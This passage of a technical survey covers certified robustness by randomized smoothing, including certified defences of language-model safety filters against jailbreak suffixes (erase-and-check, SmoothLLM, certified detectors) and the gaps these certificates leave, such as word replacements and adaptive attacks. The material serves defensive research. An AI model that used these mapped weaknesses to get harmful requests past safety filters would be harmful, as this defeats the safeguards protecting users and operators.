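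The smoothing distribution adds independent noise to each numerical feature. For each feature, the certifier combines all the stumps that use it and calculates how likely each combined score is. It then uses dynamic programming, which adds up the scores one feature at a time and keeps a table of the possible totals and their probabilities.

Suppose three stumps use different features and return 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and otherwise return 0. The table develops as follows.

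| Features included | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.100 | 0.900 | – | – |
| Two | 0.020 | 0.260 | 0.720 | – |
| Three | 0.006 | 0.092 | 0.398 | 0.504 |

The average exceeds 0.5 when the total is at least 2, so p_A = 0.398 + 0.504 = 0.902. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' formula gives a certified radius of about 0.65.

Hundreds of features produce too many combinations of scores to list, but many combinations have the same total. Horváth and colleagues keep the number of totals small by rounding the scores to a grid, typically of 100 steps. For an ensemble of more than 500 stumps that distinguishes handwritten twos from sixes, the calculation took about 1.2 seconds for around 2,000 images. Sampling typically uses 100,000 copies of a single input.

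Many tables also contain categorical features, such as a person's occupation, to which Gaussian noise can't be added. Horváth and colleagues leave these features unperturbed. For each one, they calculate how far the worst possible replacement would move the ensemble's average. If the attacker may change r₀ categorical features, they add up the r₀ largest effects and shift the whole distribution of totals by that amount.

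In the example, suppose a fourth stump uses a categorical feature and returns 1, but would return 0 if the attacker changed the category. Before the change, at least two of the other three stumps must return 1, so p_A is still 0.902. After it, all three must return 1, which has probability 0.504. The joint certificate therefore covers this change of category only if the numerical change is at most 0.005.

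For numerical features alone, the method considerably improved on an earlier certificate for tree-based models. In the task with twos and sixes, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.8 rose from 23.0% to 89.6%. On a set of diabetes records, with a radius of 0.05 limiting the total change across all features, it rose only from 68.2% to 72.1%.

Unlike the exact search that Lee and colleagues ran on decision trees, this method doesn't improve on the general bound for a given p_A. Both approaches require a model whose parts can be handled separately, which rules out large language models.

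### Deletion patterns with the same result

Graph neural networks are too complicated in structure for this calculation, but many deletions don't affect their predictions. A two-layer network classifies a node using only the nodes at most two edges away. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a smoothing distribution that keeps the node being classified and k of the others within range, and deletes the rest.

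A kept node can't affect the prediction if it has lost its connection to the node being classified. In one example, the node being classified has nine others within range and k = 3 of them are kept, so there are 84 ways to choose which to keep. Keeping nodes 1, 3 and 6 gives the same prediction as keeping 1, 3 and 7, because nodes 6 and 7 are both cut off. The certifier runs the network once on nodes 1 and 3 and counts the result twice. Choices that leave the same nodes connected form an equivalence class, and the exact vote requires only one model call per class.

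To find the classes, the algorithm starts from the node being classified and adds connected neighbours one at a time. Whenever it reaches a set with fewer than k neighbours, it counts the ways to fill the remaining places with disconnected nodes. It doesn't need to run the network to do this.

Scholten and colleagues tested the method on three citation networks. They counted exactly when there were at most about 100,000 deletion patterns and used sampling otherwise. When they kept about 3% of the nodes within range, exact counting was possible for 72% of the nodes in Cora-ML, 94% in Citeseer and 81% in PubMed. For Cora-ML, the number of model calls averaged 23% of the number of patterns. When they kept 10%, exact counting was possible for only about half of the nodes in Cora-ML.

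The saving depends on the graph being sparse. If every node is connected to every other, no kept node is cut off, and looking for equivalence classes takes longer than trying all the patterns. The certificate also assumes the attacker changes the nodes' attributes but not the edges. With deletion alone, the attacker could add edges that give a controlled node more routes to the node being classified.

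### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a filter that decides whether a prompt to a chat model is harmful. The attacker starts with a harmful request and adds up to d tokens to stop the filter recognising it as harmful. The paper's method, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens in every way that could undo such an addition, then runs the filter on the received prompt and on each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt.

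One of the shortened versions must be the attacker's original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, the system will reject every altered prompt that the threat model allows. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. This was 92% on 520 requests for a filter that prompts the language model Llama 2, and 100% on 120 requests for one based on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. Because Llama 2's answers vary from call to call, its guarantee concerns the average detection rate.

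The extra checks matter because the DistilBERT filter is easy to fool on its own. In an attack by Kumar and colleagues, appending 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

The number of versions to check depends mainly on where the attacker can add tokens. The next table gives this number for a received prompt of 40 tokens, counting the unmodified prompt as one version.

| Where tokens may be added | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
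|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 118 | 611 |
| Scattered | 10,701 | about 619 billion |

With DistilBERT, checking a prompt for scattered tokens took an average of 0.32 seconds when up to two tokens could be erased, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

Certified accuracy doesn't measure performance on safe prompts, so a filter that flagged every prompt would score 100%. When up to 20 tokens could be erased from the end, the Llama 2 version accepted 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version 98%. DistilBERT also accepted 98.3% when it checked for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt. Llama 2 did worse in that setting, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens because its accuracy had dropped too far and its running time had grown too long. DistilBERT probably did better because they trained it on shortened safe prompts.

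These results come from short prompts, averaging about 14 tokens, on harmless subjects such as the life of Marie Curie. Longer prompts need many more checks, each of which could cause a false alarm. For a 500-token prompt, looking for one block of up to 20 tokens means checking 9,811 versions of it.

Some false alarms are unavoidable even with a perfect filter. "Explain how not to poison a dog" is a safe request, but deleting "not" makes it harmful. Erase-and-check has to reject it, because an attacker could have inserted "not" into the harmful request. An attacker could also get a safe prompt rejected by adding harmful text. Kumar and colleagues don't certify against this, since users have little reason to make their own safe prompts look harmful.

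The paper analyses a majority-vote variant to show why erase-and-check doesn't use one. The variant deletes up to d tokens from the end of a prompt and rejects the prompt only if the filter flags most of the resulting versions. The vote can't certify a suffix longer than d/2 tokens. The suffix must also be shorter than the number of versions of the original request that the filter flags, which may be small because a harmful request often becomes harmless once its last few words are missing. If the filter flags only four versions, the vote can certify at most three added tokens, while erase-and-check certifies all d.

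Kumar and colleagues also tested faster variants of their method that give no guarantee. One variant checks only a random 30% of the shortened prompts. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the original request only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have classified other shortened prompts as harmful.

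The guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces or deletes a word of the original request, erasing tokens can't restore the original, so the certificate doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

### Which of these methods are smoothing?

Splitting noise, the stump ensembles and the graph method with equivalence classes are smoothing in the strict sense for the features they perturb. They differ from ordinary randomised smoothing only in that they calculate p_A exactly.

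GNNCert also counts as smoothing if we treat choosing one of the 30 groups at random as drawing a perturbed copy. The winning class's vote share is then p_A, and each changed edge can reduce it by at most 1/30. Xia and colleagues describe their method as an application of the smoothing framework.

TextGuard uses the same counting argument, but it was designed for an attacker who changes the training data and therefore the classifiers. A smoothing proof assumes the base classifier stays the same, so it doesn't apply to that attack. TextGuard's guarantee instead relies on the fact that most of the classifiers were trained without the trigger.

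Erase-and-check's guarantee requires only that the original request be among the versions it checks, so it uses neither a majority nor shared copies. It can therefore certify prompts against suffixes longer than the request itself, with suffix length limited only by computing time and the number of safe prompts it wrongly rejects.

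## How large are the certificates for language models, and what limits them?

Smoothing takes a vote over a fixed set of classes, but a chat model answers in free text, and two harmless answers to the same question can differ in every word. A certificate for a language model therefore has to concern a yes-or-no question about the prompt or the answer.

### Turning free text into a yes-or-no question

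Chen and colleagues describe three such questions. The simplest is whether a safety detector classifies the prompt as harmful. The detector scores the prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector averages this score over many perturbed copies of the prompt and flags the prompt if the average, p_A, reaches a threshold τ. A certificate proves that a harmful prompt's average stays at or above τ after any change within the radius.

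A certificate can also apply to the first word of the answer, because many attackers try to make the model begin with "sure". In this case, p_A is the probability that the model begins with anything else, and τ is 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens. As long as p_A stays above τ, "sure" has a probability below 1/V and can't be the most likely first word. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks designed to produce a different opening.

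In the most general version, a judge labels each answer safe or unsafe, and p_A is the share of perturbed copies that lead to a safe answer. The judge could instead check whether a program works or a calculation is right.

Most results concern detectors because the other two questions need thresholds close to 1. After one token changes, masking at a rate of b can't guarantee a score above b. To guarantee safe answers on 99% of copies after one change, masking would have to hide at least 99% of the prompt. To rule out "sure" with a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have to hide 99.998%. No chat model could give a useful answer from what remains. A detector's threshold can be close to 0, though this causes more false alarms on safe prompts.

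Chen and colleagues expect the judge version to remain difficult without extra information about the network, and they certify only detectors. Their guarantee therefore covers the detector's verdict on the prompt, not the answer the chat model would give if the prompt got through.

### About two tokens anywhere in the prompt

They tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and built each detector by giving new instructions to one of four language models from 2023 and 2024. They drew a million perturbed copies of each request and calculated a lower bound on p_A with 99% confidence per request.

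The first table gives average certified radii when the noise affects 10% of the prompt and the attacker may make replacements anywhere. The radii in the last row are in characters instead of tokens.

| Noise | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| Replaced tokens | 2.02 | 1.54 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| Replaced characters | 3.84 | 3.16 | 3.24 | 2.25 |

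On average, the best detector is certified against two changed tokens, or against slightly fewer than four changed characters, too few to cover replacing a five-letter word.

The radii are larger when the attacker can change only the later part of the prompt. Chen and colleagues tested this by keeping the first ten tokens of each request intact and appending 20 copies of a padding string. They perturbed everything after the tenth token, not just the padding, because a defender can't know where an attacker's suffix begins. The next table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Its last column, calculated from the masking formula, shows the largest radius that any detector could reach.

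| Noise rate | Masked tokens | Replaced tokens | Replaced characters | Ceiling for masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.87 | 3.72 | 2.93 | 4 |
| 25% | 6.57 | 6.41 | 5.26 | 7 |
| 50% | 12.35 | 11.47 | 7.13 | 14 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

The average radii of 6.4 to 6.6 tokens come from the default rate of 25%. AdvBench requests are mostly short, so the ten protected tokens often contain much of the request. This probably explains why the detector recognised almost every copy as harmful and why the averages are so close to the ceiling. A better detector could raise the averages very little at these settings.

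The guarantee covers replaced tokens in the perturbed region, but not changes to the first ten tokens or a suffix of arbitrary length. At a rate of 100%, no change after the tenth token can affect the verdict, but only because the detector ignores everything the user wrote there, including words that may change what the request means.

### The decision threshold

All these radii depend on a threshold of τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The smoothed detector flags a prompt if about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. For masking, d changed tokens are certified if

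b^d − (1 − p_A) ≥ τ.

Under a majority vote, τ is 0.5, and a classifier has to mask more than half the text to certify even one changed token. With the lower threshold, masking a tenth of the tokens can certify up to four changed tokens, because 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 is still above τ. Radii certified with the lower threshold are therefore not comparable with those of RanMASK or the other majority-vote classifiers.

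When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six test configurations, the average radius fell to zero. At a masking rate of 10%, the highest score that can be guaranteed after one token changes is 0.1, and only if the detector flags every masked copy of the original. A higher masking rate can support a higher threshold. At 25%, one changed token could be certified with τ = 0.1 if p_A were at least 0.85, but two could not.

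A low threshold is useful only if perturbed copies of ordinary prompts almost never look harmful. Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by testing harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a set of questions for chat models, and warn that this is not an independent estimate of the false alarm rate. The threshold may come from the 99% upper confidence bound on a rate when none of 100,000 samples is positive, since the two values are equal. Judging the detector requires a false alarm rate on a fresh and varied set of prompts as well as the radii, because a detector that flagged every prompt would have an unlimited radius.

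The low threshold also requires many samples. With 10,000 copies per prompt instead of a million, and the same measured success rates, the average radius in the six configurations would fall from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for replacement. A detector in daily use would also need many samples. After an attack, the guaranteed score may be barely above τ, and the detector would then need about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of finding one that looks harmful. Erase-and-check also rejects a prompt if one version looks harmful, but it needs only 21 versions to cover a suffix of up to 20 tokens.

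### When the noise removes the harmful words

Random noise sometimes hides the very words that make a request harmful. Chen and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the radius. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal leaves nothing harmful in the request. If the noise affects each token with probability b, it affects all K of them in a share b^K of the copies. A detector that judges by meaning gives those copies a score of zero, so

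p_A ≤ 1 − b^K.

Suppose a request is harmful because of two words, one for the action and one for the target. At a noise rate of 25%, both are lost in 6.25% of the copies, so p_A can't exceed 0.9375. With masking, the guaranteed score is then at most 0.1875 after one token changes and zero after two. Substituting the limit on p_A into the masking formula shows that the radius is always smaller than K, the number of words that make the request harmful, whatever the noise rate. A detector could exceed this limit only by flagging copies that have lost all the harmful words, and it would then be likely to flag safe prompts as well.

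Chen and colleagues tested how the limit changes with length by repeating each request up to five times within one prompt, estimating K by hand, and certifying the Llama-3-8B detector again. The last column gives the limit for replacement at a rate of 25%.

| Repetitions | Masking, 10% | Masking, 25% | Replacement, 10% | Replacement, 25% | Limit from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
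| 2 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.22 | 3.26 | 4.54 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 5.90 | 3.82 | 5.34 | 6.16 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 6.84 | 3.94 | 6.62 | 7.96 |

For single requests, the noise limit almost equals the estimated limit set by meaning, which is 2.12 tokens. With five repetitions, the limit set by meaning rises to 14.60 tokens, while the noise limit reaches only 7.96. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise being more likely to remove necessary information as a request gets longer.

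Their formula suggests a different cause. Repeating a request increases K, which lowers the chance of losing all the harmful words. At a noise rate of 25%, that chance is about 1.3% when K is 3.12, the average for single requests, and less than one in a billion after five repetitions. In the longer prompts, the noise rate and the threshold limit the radius. For masking, they cap it at four tokens at a 10% rate and seven at 25%, and the measured radii level off just below these values. Replacement has no strict ceiling, so the noise limit can exceed seven, but certifying an eighth token would require a p_A much closer to 1 than a million samples can establish.

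More noise therefore raises the average radius for long prompts and lowers it for short ones. Masking a quarter of the tokens instead of a tenth raised it from 3.88 to 6.84 for five repetitions but lowered it from 1.82 to 1.44 for single requests. Repeated requests are also an easy case, because each copy carries the whole meaning. A long natural prompt may still depend on two or three words, and its radius would then stay small.

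### SmoothLLM and the fragility assumption

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) smooths the chat model itself instead of a detector. It makes N copies of a prompt, typically no more than 20, and changes a share q of the characters in each, for instance by replacing them with random ones. The chat model answers every copy, a judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

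SmoothLLM relies on the suffixes that attack programs produce being fragile. One such program succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to the language model Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2. Replacing 10% of the characters in its suffixes cut success to below 1%, and so did SmoothLLM with more than six copies. The noise also harms ordinary answers. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

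To derive a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is k-unstable, which means that the attack fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix change. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let SmoothLLM replace M = ⌊qm⌋ characters with random ones from an alphabet of v. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is then

α = Σ [C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] × P_i,

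where i runs from k to the smaller of M and m_S. The part in square brackets is the probability that i of the replaced characters lie in the suffix. P_i is the probability that at least k of those i differ from the originals, since a random replacement may be the same character:

P_i = Σ C(i, j) × ((v − 1)/v)^j × (1/v)^(i−j), with j running from k to i.

The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack, which has probability

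Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), with t running from ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

(The published formula for α has C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i). This must be a misprint, because the probabilities would not add up to 1.)

For Llama 2, the attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, including 95 in the suffix. Suppose k = 5, v = 100 and N = 10. If SmoothLLM replaces 10% of the characters, α is about 0.99, and the defence would fail less than once in a billion attempts. If it replaces 5%, α is only about 0.50, and the defence would succeed about 62% of the time.

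Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying". It concerns the attack rather than the model, and no one can test it on attacks that don't exist yet. If an attacker finds a suffix that survives more changes than assumed, the guarantee fails even though the formula is correct. Robey and colleagues found that an attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better than the ordinary one. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, a stronger attack with full access to the defence lowered the refusal rate to between 62% and 68%, so a suffix's fragility seems to depend on how the attacker searches for it.

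The certificate of Chen and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only the p_A measured on the given prompt, but it covers much smaller changes. With the same kind of character noise, the Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of about three characters, while the average suffix is 95 characters long. SmoothLLM's much larger guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption.

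### A probabilistic version

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna with 500 harmful requests and two attack programs. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially but never reached zero. They therefore replace the strict assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more characters of the suffix change. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability

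α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least k of the replaced characters lie in the suffix].

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked case, an organisation wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. For one of the attacks on Llama 2, the attack's measured success rate after k changes was about 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which drops below 0.05 at k = 6. With a prompt of 240 characters, a suffix of 100 and a tenth of the characters replaced, α is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two would be enough, because a tie counts as a success for the defence.

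The formula requires ε to hold for each suffix, but the measured rate is an average over many. Suppose that, after six changes, 95% of suffixes always fail and 5% always succeed. The average success rate is 5%, as required, but voting can't help against the suffixes that always succeed. The defence would succeed about 95% of the time with any number of copies, whereas the formula gives more than 99.99% with ten.

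Kumarappan and Mehrotra list several limits of their work. The assumption needs testing on other attacks and models, the fitted curves may not carry over to them, and both tested models have only seven billion parameters. The analysis assumes that the effects of separate character changes are largely independent, which may be wrong for attacks that exploit the structure of language. Choosing ε takes expert judgement. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence's random copies. The result is therefore better described as a forecast for known attacks than as a certificate that proves robustness to every permitted change.

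### Noise-augmented alignment

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) claims a much larger average certified radius of 14.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B, with 70% of the user's tokens shown to the model.

Cheng and colleagues' method leaves the system's own instructions and the chat template intact, assuming an attacker can't alter them. It hides a random selection of the user's tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, so the visible tokens keep their positions and the input contains no unfamiliar blank symbol. They also train the model on these incomplete prompts to recognise harmful requests from fragments. A majority vote determines whether to refuse or comply.

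The design is sensible, and training on incomplete prompts can raise p_A without affecting the proof. But the radius is wrong. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides every token the attacker changed. The proof ends with the condition

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ),

which is Levine and Feizi's condition for masking. The theorem and the algorithm use p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ instead. With 70% of tokens visible, one changed token gives ρ = 0.3. The proof then requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible, while the algorithm requires only 0.4.

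With two classes, the algorithm's condition amounts to p_A > 1 − ρ. This guarantees that the original verdict still gets some votes after the change, but doesn't guarantee a majority. The condition would be nearly right for a detector with a threshold close to zero.

The next table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof allows when the vote is unanimous. It also gives accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

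| Tokens shown | Reported median radius | Largest valid radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

Some of the figures don't follow even from the faulty condition. Cheng and colleagues used 100,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%, so a unanimous vote gives a lower bound on p_A of about 0.99993. With 70% of tokens visible, the algorithm could then certify at most 7 tokens, but the reported median is 8 and the reported average is 14.6. The paper's text also gives SmoothLLM's certified accuracy as 4.2%, but the table gives it as 62.1% and lists 4.2 as the radius.

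The training may still have made the model more resistant to known attacks. One attack program's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless questions fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. The evidence for this resistance comes only from attack tests, and the 94.1% is hard to reconcile with the 67.9% in the table above, since the paper describes both as MMLU accuracy.

### Text and images together

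In May 2026, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* extended the likelihood-ratio proof to inputs with a discrete and a continuous part, such as a caption and a picture. A caption and a picture that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so the certificate has to cover a detector that reads both against an attacker who can change both.

The smoothing distribution adds token noise to the text and independent Gaussian noise to the image. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy is therefore the product of its text and image ratios. The worst-case classifier ranks copies by this product, so separate certificates for text and images do not together give a joint certificate.

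The calculation is simple if the text noise is masking. Copies that show a changed token contribute nothing to the guarantee. The remaining share, b^d, behaves as under ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so after d changed tokens and an image change of length r the guaranteed score is

b^d × Φ(Φ⁻¹((p_A − 1 + b^d) / b^d) − r/σ).

Suppose b = 0.9, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.95 and the classifier decides by majority. The image radius is 0.82 if the text stays the same, 0.73 after one changed token, 0.50 after three and 0.18 after five. Separate certificates would cover either five changed tokens or an image change of 0.82, but not both at once.

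For replacement noise, the text ratio takes more values, and the paper sums one Gaussian term for each group of text copies. The combined ratio varies continuously because the image noise does, so a computer can find one exact cut-off without counting any group fractionally, unlike in the purely discrete case.

The main experiment ran LLaVA-Guard, a safety detector for text and images, on memes that it classified as harmful only when given both the picture and the text. Of 400 such memes, the paper reports averages for 100 that at least one method could certify. The experiment used 10,000 copies per meme and the threshold of Chen and colleagues.

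| Method | Average image radius | Average tokens in a suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one token) | 3.07 |

These averages leave out examples with no certificate. If the 100 are a subset of the 400, the joint method's average over all 400 is only about 0.8 tokens.

The low threshold also accounts for most of the image radius. With a threshold τ, the Gaussian radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), and for σ = 1 the second term contributes 3.91. An image whose noisy copies look harmful only half the time would have a radius of 3.91, whereas a majority vote would give it a radius of zero.

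The suffix results also assume that the noise affects only the appended tokens, so the defender must know where the original prompt ends. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere, the average text radius was 1.02 tokens with text noise alone and 0.33 with both kinds of noise. The paper attributes these low values to the prompts, since changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the detector's decision.

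With more text noise, the method certifies longer suffixes but fewer examples. At a rate of 10%, it certified 82% of examples, for an average of 2.29 tokens, while at 50% it certified 59%, for an average of 4.00. With the default rate of 25% and σ = 0.5, it certified 38% of examples against three appended tokens combined with an image change of 0.5. For five or more tokens, it certified hardly any examples.

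The paper also reports a direct attack on the smoothed detector, which brought the "safe" share to about 74% within the certified limits. That would have won a majority vote, but breaking the certificate takes a share above 99.995%. The test was small, with only 20 examples and 1,000 copies per estimate, but it suggests that the joint certificate is conservative.

The method applies to any input that mixes numerical and categorical data. On census records, where an attacker could change both numbers and categories such as occupation, it certified some records against two changed categories combined with a numerical change of up to 0.75.

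Computing the full trade-off between text and image changes took about 500 seconds per example on one graphics processor, nearly all of it spent running the detector. Computing an image radius alone took 156 seconds. The memes are also an unusual sample, since only 7.5% of a broader collection of 1,680 text-and-image prompts were harmful solely in combination. The average radii for those prompts were 3.62 tokens for the text and 3.37 for the image.

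## What does a certified radius guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The certified radii reported so far range from two tokens for a safety detector to hundreds of bytes for a malware detector, but the guarantee has the same form in each case. The smoothed classifier g gives the same answer on the input x as on every input x′ within the certified radius r:

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

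For a detector with a threshold, "the same answer" means its average score stays at or above the threshold. If the certifier estimates the vote from a sample, the guarantee holds only with the stated confidence.

Suppose the film review has a certified radius of four words under masking, with 99.9% confidence. The smoothed classifier then returns "negative" for every text of the same length that differs from the review in at most four words, unless this was one of the rare runs that produce a false certificate.

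The guarantee also applies if the review is itself an altered version of another text. If the attacker changed at most four words, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer on the original, so the attack didn't change the answer, even if nobody noticed it. The guarantee doesn't show that the answer is correct or account for what the changed words mean, and it doesn't extend to other classifiers or larger changes.

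### A certified answer can be wrong

A certificate only bounds the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that returns the same class for every text, which has a certificate on every input although its answers are worthless. Researchers usually describe the bounded distance as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the classifier labels the starting input correctly. If an attacker has already altered the input and fooled the classifier, the nearest different answer may be the correct one. A certificate therefore doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the input.

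*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents an attack that makes large but visually subtle changes to an image until a certified network mislabels it and also issues a certificate with a large radius. The certificates remain valid because each altered image lies outside the certified radius of the original.

Two inputs with certified but different answers can't be too close together. Suppose a film review and an altered version of the same length get different answers, each with a certified radius of four words. If they differed in eight words or fewer, some text would lie within four words of both, and the classifier would have to give that text both answers. They must therefore differ in at least nine words. However, a deployed system receives only the altered version, so it can't measure this distance.

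Inputs that an attacker has altered may tend to have smaller certificates, because attackers usually stop soon after the classifier's answer changes. Cullen and colleagues consider this a rule of thumb with no theoretical backing, and the attack on certified images was designed to defeat it.

Certified accuracy counts answers that are both certified and correct, so researchers can measure it only on labelled data. It doesn't give the share of certified answers that are right. Suppose a classifier is both right and certified on 700 of 1,000 test reviews. Its certified accuracy is 70%, whatever happens on the other 300. If those reviews have no certificates, every certified answer is right, but if they all have certificates for wrong answers, only 70% of the certified answers are right.

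### When a small change alters the meaning

Adding "not" to "the plot is thin" takes one edit and reverses the judgement. If the original sentence has a certified radius of one edit, the smoothed classifier must give both sentences the same label, so one of those labels must be wrong. In general, if the certified radius includes a text whose correct label differs from the original's, the classifier must mislabel at least one text within that radius.

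How soon this happens depends on the task. Huang and colleagues note that sentiment may depend on a single adjective, while detecting fake news typically relies on features of the whole article. A radius of six words is therefore plausible for a long news article but far too large for a one-line review.

Chen and colleagues estimate this limit for harmful requests from K, the number of tokens that make a request harmful. A judge who always recognised harm would change the verdict if those K tokens were removed, so the verdict can stay constant only up to a radius of K − 1. They annotated 50 requests themselves and estimated an average limit of 2.12 tokens. Their best detector, which used GPT-4o, had an average certified radius of 2.02. For changed characters, the limit was 4.04 and the radius was 3.84.

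On this evidence, a better bound or a better model could add very little to the average radius on these requests without creating false alarms. The true limit may be lower still, because replacing words can change the meaning in fewer edits than removing them. Removing "build" from "Explain how to build a bomb" might leave enough to suggest harm, but replacing it with "defuse" makes the request safe.

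The limit set by meaning applies to a perfect judge, but a detector can exceed it if it keeps flagging requests that are no longer harmful. If masking hides 10% of the tokens, "build" is visible in 90% of the copies of "Explain how to build a bomb". To certify one changed token, p_A has to exceed 0.9, so the detector must flag some copies in which "build" is hidden. The same copies can come from "Explain how to defuse a bomb". Because the threshold is low, a few of them are enough to flag that request too, so the certificate for the harmful request guarantees a false alarm on the safe one.

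Long suffixes cause the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that appending "answer by refusing and explaining why this is dangerous" could make a harmful request harmless. A detector with an unlimited radius for suffixes would still have to flag the modified request.

### Excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this failure as the counterpart of ordinary adversarial examples. A classifier is excessively invariant if it keeps its answer after an input change that should alter the answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether robust models are more prone to this failure.

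In one experiment, researchers took images of handwritten digits, found similar images of other digits, and copied over parts of the difference until the original seemed to show a new digit. Forty people then labelled the results. When the attack could change any pixel but aimed to change as few as possible, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 55 of 100 images. The median successful attack changed 25 of the 784 pixels.

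On these images, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 80% of the time. Two models designed to resist such sparse changes, whose resistance was measured by attacks, agreed only 38% and 47% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a certified model, which had a certified accuracy of 87% against changes of up to 0.4 to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, its agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but the radius included many images that people read as different digits.

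Levine and Feizi's median certificate covers changes to at most eight pixels, far fewer than the 25 that typically changed the human label. The certified region therefore probably contains few images that people would label differently, although a well-chosen change to fewer than 25 pixels may be enough to change the human label for some digits.

Ordinary test data does not reveal this fault. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a standard collection of digits contains hardly any images between two classes, so a model can use features that work on the collection but don't define the digit, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps to predict an 8. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

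Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off in text models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the hypothesis was that employers had continued to drive. After an antonym swap changed "employers" to "employee", the model still predicted with 99.5% confidence that the hypothesis followed from a premise about employers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, meaning that a synonym swap changed the model's answer or an antonym swap left it unchanged.

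| Model | Training | Synonym attacks | Antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT | SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT | Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER's training on random synonym swaps also made the models keep the same prediction after more antonym swaps. The increase was moderate, and most of these failures already occurred with ordinary training. Some of the unchanged predictions may be correct, because swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the relation between two sentences. The balanced method of Chen, Ji and Evans trains the model to represent synonym versions as similar and antonym versions as different. It greatly reduces the antonym failures but loses more than half of SAFER's improvement against synonyms. The experiment tested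 only the effect of training, not SAFER's certificates.

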